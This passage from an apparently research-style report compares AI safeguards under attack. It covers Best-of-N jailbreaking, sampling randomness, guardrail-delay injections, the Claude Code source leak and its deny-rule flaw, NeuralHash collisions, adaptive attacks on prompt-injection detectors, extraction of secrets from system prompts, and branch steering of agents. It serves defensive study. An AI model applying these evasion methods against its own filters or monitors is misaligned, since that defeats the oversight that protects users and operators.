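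Sampling has a much larger effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different decisions under different settings. Models that judge other models' answers vary too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two such judges changed their verdicts 13% to 14% of the time at temperature 1 and 3% to 8% of the time at temperature 0.

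### More draws for a patient attacker

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., December 2024) showed how much an attacker can gain from this variation. A program made small random changes to the spelling of a harmful request and kept sending new versions until the model gave a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once, 41% within 100 altered tries, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50% within 100 altered tries and 89% within 10,000. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates don't describe current ones.

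The randomness came from the attacker's changes and the model's sampling. Turning sampling off lowered the success rate after 10,000 tries by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, so the attacker's changes accounted for most of the success. Sampling also made successes hard to repeat. Texts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. With sampling off, a text tended to work either every time or never.

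Variation that the defender didn't design therefore gives a persistent attacker more chances to succeed, but it also makes any single attack less certain. Someone who wants one harmful answer from a chatbot can ask again, while someone who plants text in a bill may get only one try before a person notices, and so will care much more about certainty. But if the defender catches only one failed attempt in twenty, an attacker with a 30% chance per try still succeeds about 90% of the time, as calculated earlier.

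Later studies found that repeating the same request can work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and had another language model judge whether each reply was specific and convincing. By that measure, Llama 2 answered none of the requests when asked once and half of them when asked 100 times each. Some of that increase may be false, because the judging model also had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

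Researchers disagree about how fast the attacker's odds improve. Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

−log(*ASR*) = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *ASR* is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The two Claude figures above give a *b* of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many tries cut −log(*ASR*) roughly in half. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested small open models and found no fixed exponent. As tries accumulated, the share of unbroken requests fell faster than a fixed power law would predict. A developer who extrapolates from a short test may therefore underestimate a patient attacker.

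Some designs give attackers more chances to succeed by retrying than others. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of having a model check requests. In SAGE, the protected model judges the request and answers it in a single reply, so each retry also resamples the safety verdict. In SelfDefend, a separate model gives the verdict with its own sampling turned off. The table shows how many of 100 disguised harmful requests got a harmful answer at least once in 100 tries.

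| Protected model | Its sampling | No defense | SAGE | SelfDefend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 96 | 59 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 83 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | On | 97 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Off | 74 | 0 | 17 |

Turning off the protected model's sampling helped SAGE far more than it helped SelfDefend. The Gemma rows also show why a success rate per try can mislead. With sampling on, SAGE stopped 99.8% of tries, but attacks still got through on 12 requests, compared with 10 for a separate classifier that stopped only 95.6% of tries.

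Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same input. This only removes the extra chances an attacker gets from resubmitting an identical input, and the attacker can still change the input. When Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the disguised requests, one such classifier's failures on the Llama model rose from 13 to 57.

An owner can also reduce the noise by running the judge several times and taking a majority vote. If the judge wrongly allows an action 10% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts will allow it less than 1% of the time. But if it wrongly allows the action 60% of the time, the majority will do so 68% of the time. Voting makes the judge's most common verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong, and five verdicts cost about five times as much as one.

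### Rehearsing on an open model

Keeping a model on a server keeps attackers from getting an exact copy, but they can practice on a similar model that anyone can download. The attack texts that Zhou and colleagues developed on one open guardrail model also worked, unchanged, on guardrails built from eight others, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to get past one model were usually hard to get past others, so an attacker can also use an open model to find out which requests are worth trying. But practicing on a similar model is less reliable than practicing on a copy. Trajectory Labs used injections developed against an earlier Claude model, and they hardly ever worked on the newer ones.

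### Making the guard too slow to use

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to delay guardrails rather than to get harmful actions approved. Many model-based guardrails write out an analysis before each verdict, and the agent has to wait for it. An attacker can prolong that analysis by placing text on a web page or in a file. In their tests, the guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In complete agent systems, the wait grew to as much as 18 times normal for an agent operating a desktop computer and 148 times for a group of agents working together. At 148 times, a check that normally takes two seconds would take about five minutes. Where several agents share one guardrail, a single poisoned document can delay all of them.

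A limit on the length of the analysis doesn't solve this, because the owner must still decide what happens when the guardrail reaches the limit without a verdict. Allowing the action lets the attacker bypass the guardrail, while blocking it lets the attacker stop legitimate work. Better models may not help either. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable guardrails could produce even longer analyses, although PromptArmor's detection improved with model capability.

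The banking gate barely has this problem, since it decides in microseconds and writes no analysis. Anthropic's classifier should also be less exposed than most, because it reasons at length only about actions that its initial one-word verdict flags, and it is never given the files and web pages where an attacker would plant the text.

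## How much a copy of the safeguard helps an attacker

The four views rest partly on different guesses about how much an attacker gains from a copy. If an attacker with access only to the live system can do nearly as well, keeping the safeguard secret or constantly changing it achieves little. If a copy helps a lot, an owner who can't prove that the safeguard has no gaps has good reason to guard it closely. Real cases can help settle this, but only if investigators first check what attackers could already do without the copy.

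How much a copy helps also depends on whether attackers can run it, read it, or both. Reading it may show them why an input passes and what to test next. The best-known leak of an AI safeguard mostly let outsiders read something they could already run.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code consists of a program on the user's computer and a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. When the model requests a command, the program checks it against the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the command, while other rules allow it or require the program to ask the user first.

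Anthropic's engineers write this program in readable files, and a tool called a bundler compresses them into one file for customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), an update at the end of March accidentally included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full source. Chaofan Shou, a researcher, found it within hours and posted a link. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic promptly removed the package, but developers had already made more than 40,000 copies. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

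Two days after the leak, Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, described a flaw in the permission system in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). In some circumstances, Claude Code did not check a command against the user's deny rules and asked for approval instead of refusing. Asking protects users less than refusing, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Adversa AI adds that some unattended jobs approve such requests automatically.

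| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 or 31 March | Anthropic releases version 2.1.88 with the debugging file |
| 31 March | Shou posts the link, and copies of the source spread |
| 1 April | Anthropic releases version 2.1.90 |
| 2 April | Adversa AI reports that Claude Code does not always enforce deny rules |
| 4 April | Adversa AI adds that version 2.1.90 seems to have fixed the flaw |
| 9 and 10 April | Anthropic repairs more faults in deny rules |

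The first row gives two dates because *Inside Claude Code* puts the release on 30 March and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) puts it on 31 March.

The date of the fix is less certain than the table suggests. In its update, Adversa AI wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw, and it matched the flaw to one item in the release notes for version 2.1.90. That item concerns commands for PowerShell, a Windows command line that Claude Code had begun supporting a week earlier as an optional preview. Adversa AI had found its flaw in the code that checks commands for Bash, a different command line. Anthropic may have repaired both and mentioned only one. Later repairs also involve deny rules that produced a prompt when they should have blocked something, but none clearly matches Adversa AI's description. The notes show that Anthropic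 was repairing this part of the program in early April, but not when it fixed this flaw.

### What the leak added

The leak gave attackers no new ability to run the safeguard, because every customer already had the program that checks deny rules. Anthropic mistakenly uploaded its original code instead of only the finished version that computers run (Fortune, 2026).

The finished version of Claude Code was also readable, with some effort. In *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, Savchenko examined the compressed file, 13 megabytes of code in 16,824 lines. The bundler had shortened variable names and removed spaces, but it had not scrambled the logic or hidden any text. Savchenko extracted about 148,000 pieces of text in under two seconds, including the instructions Claude Code gives its model. When Savchenko gave the file to Claude, the model explained how the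 code worked.

Savchenko sells a tool for scrambling code and so has a reason to stress how little ordinary compression hides, but other evidence points the same way. Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, and that Anthropic responded with a takedown notice. A researcher at the security company Cymulate found two flaws in 2025 by reverse engineering the program with help from language models, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government list of vulnerabilities, describes a third flaw, which let harmful commands past a check meant for commands that only read data. Anthropic had fixed that one too before March 2026.

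These earlier discoveries are an imperfect comparison because a similar mistake had already exposed Claude Code's source in February 2025. Researchers looking for flaws later that year may have worked from an old readable version.

The 2026 leak added some things that the compressed file lacked. Savchenko lists engineers' comments and to-do notes, the original names of 1,884 files, and switches for unreleased features. Adversa AI quotes a comment in which an engineer explains the shortcut that caused the deny-rule flaw and describes the result as a safe default. Adversa AI also found a newer version of the check in the source, which enforced deny rules correctly but which Anthropic had not switched on in public releases. Someone reading half a million lines of code can use comments like the engineer's to decide where to look first.

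Even so, a patient attacker didn't need them. The faulty logic was in the program that customers ran, and when the flaw was triggered, the program displayed a message stating that it had not fully checked the command. Someone experimenting with Claude Code could have noticed that message and worked out the flaw.

Adversa AI says it found the flaw within hours of the source becoming public, which suggests that readable code sped up the search. But many people began studying Claude Code that week, and the extra attention might have led someone to find the flaw in the compressed version too. Adversa AI's description of the case as a failure of security through obscurity seems only partly right, because Anthropic had already sent the check to every customer, so it was barely hidden even before the source became public.

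The leak also didn't include the Claude model, which an attacker would have to get past before the permission rules mattered. SecurityWeek quotes Adversa AI as saying that in the company's tests, Claude recognized some obviously malicious commands and refused to run them. Adversa AI expects a better-disguised injection could succeed, but an attacker would have to develop it without a copy of the model.

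### NeuralHash

A copy made much more difference with NeuralHash, a fixed image-matching model that Apple planned to use on iPhones. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit number, called a hash, that was meant to stay the same if someone resized or recompressed the photo. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's staff could examine the matching photos.

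The model was already on people's phones, although Apple had not yet started using it. On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to extract it. Within a day Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, had produced two completely different images with the same hash. Other people soon published tools that altered a picture until it had whatever hash the user chose.

Nobody could have built an image to match a chosen hash by probing the live system, because Apple had designed the matching so that even the phone would not learn whether a photo matched. Random guessing was also impractical, since hitting a chosen 96-bit value would take about 8 × 10^28 images on average if hashes were spread evenly. With a copy of the network, an attacker could calculate which pixel changes would bring the hash closer to the target, and find a match on an ordinary computer.

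To get an innocent person's account flagged, an attacker would have needed collisions with hashes in Apple's database. Phones would hold those hashes only in encrypted form, and extracting the model didn't reveal them, so the attacker would have had to obtain an illegal image or its hash some other way.

Apple replied that the extracted model was a generic version, not the one it would release. It also pointed to a second check, which its security review of the plan had described a few days before the extraction. After an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would run a different, unpublished hash on the matching photos before any person looked at them. An image forged to fool NeuralHash would probably fail this second check, and the forger would have no copy of the second hash to practice on.

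The reply answers the worry about false accusations better than the worry about evasion. Someone with illegal images could use a copy of NeuralHash to check whether altering an image had changed its hash. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt later showed that small changes to an image were often enough to change the hash. Apple's second check, though secret, would not catch these altered images, because it would only examine photos that had already matched on the phone.

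Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so attackers never encountered either check in real use. Most objections concerned privacy, especially the fear that governments would demand searches for other kinds of images.

### Twelve defenses and attackers who knew the design

The Claude Code and NeuralHash cases involve software that companies shipped to customers. An October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of safeguards. Its 12 defenses were meant to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

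They distinguish three levels of access:

1. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe everything that happens inside it.
2. With the first kind of black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probability that the model gives to each possible output.
3. With the second kind, the attacker sees only the final text or verdict.

White-box access amounts to having an exact copy of the safeguard. The two black-box levels can describe access to a live service, if it lets the attacker send as many inputs as the search needs.

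Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers know how a defense works, citing Kerckhoffs. They also give attackers plenty of computing power, arguing that a defense offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. They wanted to find out whether each defense could be broken at all and did not try to measure how much work it took. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether an attacker needs a copy of the safeguard than about how much effort a copy saves.

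In most of the attacks, a program proposed texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the best and revised them. In some tests, a language model wrote the texts. It learned from its scores and was given the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

| Defense | How it works | What guided the attack | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Ratings of the agent's behavior | Above 95% |
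| RPO | Adds an automatically tuned safety prompt | Output probabilities | 98% |
| RPO, second attack | Same | The model's internals | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Output probabilities | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Output probabilities | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Same | Ratings of the agent's behavior | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | The detector's verdict and confidence | Above 90% |
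| PIGuard | Separate detector | The detector's verdict and confidence | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a hidden key | Output probabilities, including those for the key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden prompt | Ratings, without knowledge of the defense | 76% |
| MELON, second attack | Same | Ratings, with full knowledge of the defense | 95% |

Only the second attack on RPO used a model's internals, and it did slightly worse than the attack that used output probabilities. This is surprising because access to the internals was decisive against NeuralHash. Nasr and colleagues attribute the result to the unpredictable effects of rewording, which make improvements much harder to calculate for text than for images.

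Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, a proprietary Google detector that outsiders can use but not copy, and against two detectors that anyone can download. PIGuard, the detector that held up best, is also openly available. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates aren't strictly comparable across defenses, but secrecy doesn't seem to have given Model Armor much of an advantage.

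But attackers might do worse if they saw only a refusal. In the attacks on detectors, the attacker received a confidence score after each try, and could use it to see whether a new text was closer to passing even when it failed. An owner who returns only "blocked" withholds this information. Many of the tests also used output probabilities, which a hosted service doesn't have to provide.

### Defenses that hide a value

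Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, so they come closest to having a key.

Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under examination. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the defense flags the text. Nasr and colleagues searched for texts that made the main model do the wrong task but still let the detector repeat the key. They succeeded in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task about as well as it would have without a defense.

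However, their program scored each candidate text partly by how likely the detector was to produce the secret key, which an outsider without the key couldn't calculate. The program made almost no progress until it found a few texts that partly worked, which it then improved quickly. That would have been much harder with only a yes or no after each try. But the published example of a successful text doesn't contain the key, so changing the key might not stop it. Unlike someone trying to read an enciphered message, an attacker can get past Data Sentinel without learning the key, as long as the detector can still repeat it.

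MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text, since the user's request was missing from the second run. The defense works best if the attacker doesn't know about the replacement request.

An attack that had no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the paper and the code, it found a way to make texts behave differently in the two runs and succeeded in 95% of cases. Keeping the design secret therefore prevented the attack in about one case in five, which is useful but not enough to rely on. This is the study's most direct measurement of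 how much secrecy helps, but it covers only one defense and a model that is now old.

### Five hundred people without a copy

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They set 40 challenges using various defenses, models and tasks. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and learned at the end whether they had succeeded. They could try again as often as they wanted.

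Participants beat every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON, and 123 on detectors under the strictest setting. On a selected set of cases, people collectively succeeded in 100%, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A case counted as a success for people if any one of them succeeded, so the 100% does not measure how often an average participant's text worked.

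None of the contestants could search a private copy, so an attacker doesn't need one to break this kind of defense. But the contestants weren't banned for failing, and they could see the agent's reasoning, which an outsider who plants text in a bill never sees. Unlimited tries without punishment on a live system help an attacker nearly as much as a copy does, and most services don't offer them to strangers. A bank that catches one failed try in twenty, for example, would have only a 0.6% chance of missing 100 failures in a row.

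### Practicing on a stand-in

An attacker without a copy can also build a substitute. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested this on a model with one filter that checks requests and another that checks the model's answers. They made the filters strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, too high a rate for most commercial products. An ordinary attack failed on every request in their test set of clearly dangerous requests.

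They then attacked the components one at a time and combined the results. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests when they had black-box access to the chain, and on 33% when they developed it on a stand-in and transferred it. The stand-in's filters used a different open model and simpler instructions.

The 33% result depended on some access to the target, because McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising texts by trying them on the target's filters individually. They expect that testing on the whole chain would also have worked, but they didn't try it. They also didn't run the attack with an exact copy of the target, which would show how much of the gap between 33% and 100% a better copy could close.

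The stand-in reduces both computing time and visible queries to the target, which the success rates don't reflect. Developing the first attack took 507 hours on a high-end processor and a long series of visible queries. The transferred attack took 15 hours, and the final attack needed at most 40 queries for each dangerous request. Even 40 failures would be risky, because a defender who catches one in twenty would miss all of them only 13% of the time. But an attacker who tries several requests may need far fewer than 40 queries for the easiest one.

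The stronger attack relied on learning which component had blocked each try, and McKenzie and colleagues note that the interface for Claude 4 Opus revealed this at the time. They recommend making all refusals look alike. To make stand-ins less useful, they suggest training filters on private data and not releasing closely related filters. If a company keeps its filter on a server but publishes a smaller version trained on the same examples, attackers can use the smaller version as a good stand-in for practice.

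### When a copy decides the outcome

How much a copy helps an attacker depends on how many tries the search needs and how many the live system allows. A defender who catches one failed try in twenty has about an even chance of noticing an attacker by the 14th failure. A copy adds little if the attacker can expect to succeed sooner than that, but if the search takes thousands of tries, the attacker's success depends almost entirely on having a copy to search in private.

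By this test, a copy would be decisive against the filters that Davies and colleagues beat with several hundred thousand queries, because an attacker who had one wouldn't need accounts exempt from bans. A copy was also decisive for forging NeuralHash collisions, because the live system returned nothing an attacker could use to guide a search. A copy would also help a good deal against the banking gate, where an outsider needs 100 tries on average and would probably be caught before succeeding.

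If an attacker would probably succeed without a copy of the safeguard, having one only saves time. MELON is an example, at least on the model tested, and so is the readable source of Claude Code. The extra time an attacker needs without a copy can still matter if the owner uses it to find and repair the flaw.

An attacker doesn't need a leak if the program runs on their own computer, because they already have a copy of the safeguard. They also don't need one if nobody watches for failed attempts, or if the defense is weak enough to fail within a few tries. Many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues beat may be this weak, but they didn't set out to measure effort, so their results don't show which would fail within a dozen tries and which would take thousands.

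Even a perfect copy of a safeguard isn't always enough to get past the whole system. The banking gate's rules don't include a customer's login, and NeuralHash didn't include Apple's second check. An owner judging how serious a leak is should therefore look at which protections are not in the leaked file, and whether an attacker could get past them unnoticed.

Better monitoring makes a copy of the safeguard more valuable to an attacker, because it stops attackers who have to probe the live system but not those who arrive with a working input. In the earlier example of the outsider and the bank, an exact copy improves the attacker's odds about sixfold if the bank catches 5% of failed attempts, and about fiftyfold if it catches half. A bank that monitors its live system closely therefore has more reason to keep its rules off other people's computers, unless it has closed the gaps a private search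 would find.

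## Whether fixed code or live models hold up better under repeated attack

An attacker without a copy of the safeguard can still attack the live system repeatedly. Supporters of fixed code expect it to hold up well because attackers can't persuade it to make an exception, while supporters of live models expect a model's judgment to last longer because it may recognize a trick that no rule covers. Three studies from 2026 tested both kinds of safeguard under pressure. In each study, some fixed code failed badly and some hardly failed at all, so being fixed can't explain the difference.

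### Passwords in a prompt

Companies often put a model's instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before any user message, and some put passwords there too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in such a prompt and tested nine setups, one with no protection. Their attacker, a program built on a language model, wrote ten messages each round, scored the replies, and used the five best messages as a starting point for the next round. It could run for up to 500 rounds and saw only the replies.

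A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words copied from the prompt. A defense counted as broken when a reply scored 0.9, which normally meant it contained all three secrets.

| Defense | What enforces it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Broke in round 9 |
| Filter on users' messages | Fixed patterns, then a model | Broke in round 39 |
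| Instructions never to reveal secrets | The model under attack | Broke in round 49 |
| Markers around users' messages | The model under attack | Broke in round 84 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | The model under attack | Broke in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | The model under attack | Broke in round 277 |
| All of these defenses together | Both | Highest score 0.10 in 5,000 attacks |
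| Filter on replies | Fixed code | No leaks |
| Everything, including the filter on replies | Both | No leaks |

The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two setups that included it, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000. They conclude that ordinary code has to enforce security, because no message can change how a text comparison works.

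This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the score both check for text from the prompt. A reply that gets past the filter will therefore score zero almost by definition, even if it gives away a password in code or spells it out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks would miss such replies. The scoring also limited the attacker, since the program built on whichever messages scored best and would not have favored one that produced a disguised password. The thousands of attacks therefore barely tested the filter against disguised replies, its weakest point.

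An attacker with the filter's code would see within a minute that it looks only for exact matches, and would aim for disguised replies from the start. Hiding the filter's list of secrets wouldn't prevent this. Filtering replies also doesn't stop an attacker from learning about a secret without getting the model to print it, by watching how the model's refusals change from one message to the next, as happened in some of the study's attacks.

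The results also don't show that defenses based on a model always fail. A score of 0.10 is too low to include even one secret. When Deep and colleagues combined every defense except the filter on replies, 23 of 5,000 attacks got something out of the model, but at most the assistant's name or a couple of phrases. By the study's measure, this combination protected the secrets as well as the filter did. The first defense to break was also partly fixed code. Its patterns had to recognize every way of asking for a secret, while the filter on replies only had to find text that its owner already knew.

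The test also used only single-message attacks and didn't measure how often the filter blocks harmless replies. The attacker and the defender both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. With normal safety settings and no other defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying defenses, and the paper recommends those tools.

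Its warning about short tests is still useful. After 25 rounds, the defense with rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst score of 0.05, which later jumped to 0.95 with almost no sign beforehand. An attacker might never get that far against a real service, since even the quickest break of a defense took more than 380 messages. A service that catches one failed try in twenty would almost certainly notice the attacker long before that.

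Deep and colleagues also suggest keeping secrets out of prompts. A separate program can hold the password and use it for the model, so the model has no password to reveal, encoded or not.

### Ten defenses against six rounds of rewriting

Protecting an agent from planted instructions is harder than protecting a chatbot's password. The password is a specific piece of text, but an attacker can phrase a planted instruction in endless ways. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an attacker that keeps rephrasing its instructions.

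The attacker sees only how often the planted text succeeds, not which defense is running. In each round, a language model takes the five most successful texts so far, proposes reasons they worked or failed, and writes a new one. After six rounds, the best new text goes into the final test. The main test has 389 cases from AgentDojo, covering banking, workplace chat and travel. The table compares the results with those of a fixed, standard attack text. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

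| Defense | What decides while the agent works | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | Frozen classifier | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Frozen classifier | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Frozen classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | A model that removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
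| DRIFT | A model that compares each step with a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Fixed code, using rules that a model updates | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Fixed code, using rules set for each task | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixed code and a program written beforehand | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

The other two defenses add a reminder or markers to what the agent reads, and more than 40% of adaptive attacks succeeded against each.

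PIGuard had the largest fall, from a perfect score to 28.0%. It is a downloadable classifier, as fixed as any rule set, that scores each sentence and deletes the ones that look like planted instructions. The adaptive texts got past it by not looking like instructions. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had altered to list the attacker's account as the payee's new details. Every sentence looked like part of a bill, so PIGuard deleted nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

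Adaptation raised the number of cases in which attacks succeeded against DRIFT, which includes a live model judge, from 10 to 25, but DRIFT still did far better than PIGuard. DataFilter, another live model, did worse than PIGuard. Neither fixed code nor live models did better as a group. The defenses that did well limit what the agent may do, while those that did badly try to recognize bad text. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that none of the 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* limit actions in this way.

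Open-ended requests, such as asking the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, make recognition harder still. In the test, 54% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard on such requests, compared with 17% when the user had specified the action and all its details. The 54% is a rough figure because it comes from only 24 cases. DRIFT, Progent and ROPE showed no such gap.

### Tracking where a value came from

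CaMeL uses the compile-and-execute design described earlier, with one model to write the program and a second, without tools, to read outside text. CaMeL also labels every value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Fixed rules check these labels before each tool call and allow or refuse it.

An injection can still make the second model return the wrong account number. But that number carries a label saying it came from an email, and a rule can block payments to accounts with that label. Rewording the email doesn't change the label, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker. The attacker would need to find a mistake in the rules or in the software that runs the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs use a subset of Python, whose flexibility makes them hard to analyze automatically, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

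*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that choose their steps as they go. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and picks a rule for each sensitive field, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule might require the value to appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's own protected records. Ordinary code then enforces the rule while the agent runs.

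A value found only in text an attacker can write will provably never reach a field with such a rule, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defense. The proof doesn't cover fields that the policy leaves open. A rule that accepts anything in the user's records would also have the same gap as the banking gate's rule on past payees. In the AutoDojo tests, 17 adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE, 12 of them in the workplace-chat tasks and none in the banking tasks.

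Four members of the AutoDojo team also built ROPE, so they had an interest in its success. But two of them had also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, and they published poor results for PIGuard. A bigger problem is that each test ran only once, so small differences, such as Progent's two fewer successful attacks after adaptation, mean little.

### What the restrictions cost

Owners don't simply choose the safest defense because it can also block ordinary work. With CaMeL, the agent completed 26.3% of its ordinary tasks instead of 66.7%, as the last column of the table shows. The banking gate would have refused to pay the altered bill because the customer hadn't named the attacker's account. For the same reason, it would also refuse a legitimate bill from a new supplier if the customer had only typed "pay this bill".

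In the AutoDojo results, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by between 25 and 51 percentage points across five models. The largest loss was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks when no defense was used. These results don't support the claim in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's loss in task completion is "comparatively modest", and they give little support to its claim that the loss is likely to shrink as models get better at planning.

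How much a defense reduces task completion also depends on the kind of task. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense. Progent had seemed to reduce completion only slightly on the first benchmark, but here it cut the rate to 6.7%, and DRIFT cut it to 18.3%. ROPE kept it at 43.3% and let through only 2.9% of adaptive attacks. (The ROPE paper gives a completion rate of 36.7% on the same benchmark, a difference of four tasks out of 60.) The AutoDojo team didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive rules for each group of tasks.

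A better model can give more protection than some of these defenses. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense carried out 1.8% of the adaptive attacks and completed 70.2% of its ordinary tasks. Adding CaMeL reduced the successful attacks from seven to two, but reduced the completed tasks to 40.4%. Few owners would accept that trade for an assistant that books hotels, though some might for one that can move money out of a bank account. Haiku's resistance comes from training, and six rounds are a mild test of it, whereas a correct rule in CaMeL will hold however many rounds the attacker tries.

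### How much the attacker learned from failure

The attack on PIGuard worked quickly, succeeding in 26.0% of cases after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Each round could involve many runs of the live agent, since in the banking tests each new text could be paired with up to 16 different customer requests. But two rounds still took only about 30 runs, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of queries that Davies and colleagues needed against commercial filters.

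In another test, AutoDojo told the attacking model why each text had failed and what score PIGuard had given it. The attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the model concentrated on getting past the filter and its texts persuaded the agent less often. Nasr and colleagues used such scores effectively, but they had much more computing power. For a weaker attacker, a copy of the filter may not be enough, because the planted text must also work on a live model that the attacker doesn't have.

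Live models inside a defense also make it harder to test. To save money, AutoDojo developed its attacks on DRIFT and Progent with a cheaper model as the judge, then ran the final test with the usual judge. An attacker who developed attacks against the usual judge would probably do better than the table shows.

### Steering a program that nobody can rewrite

CaMeL's program is safe from new instructions, but branch steering may still send it down a harmful path that it already contains. Suppose a user wants an agent to order a water filter if it costs at most $50, and to ask first if it costs more. The program is short:

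```
price = read the price on the page
if price is at most $50:
    order the filter
otherwise:
    ask the user
```

The agent operates the computer through its screen, so a vision model has to read the price. The filter costs $80, but someone has posted a customer review with a picture of a $40 price tag. If the vision model reports $40, the program orders the filter. The review contains no instruction for a detector to find, and the program runs as the planner wrote it.

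*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark with 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to a patient's dose. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a standard agent, which looks at the screen before choosing each action, and in 89.5% of cases against an agent that had committed to a plan beforehand. Fixing the plan therefore made little difference to this kind of attack, although the same fixed-plan design stopped all 51 ordinary injections on another benchmark, OS-Harm.

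### How COBRA limits each branch

The same study tests a defense called COBRA, which sets limits for every branch before the agent sees anything from outside:

1. A planning model writes the program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary code lists the program's branches and actions. The planning model then attaches constraints to each branch, such as which sites it may contact, which tools it may use and which values a field may contain.
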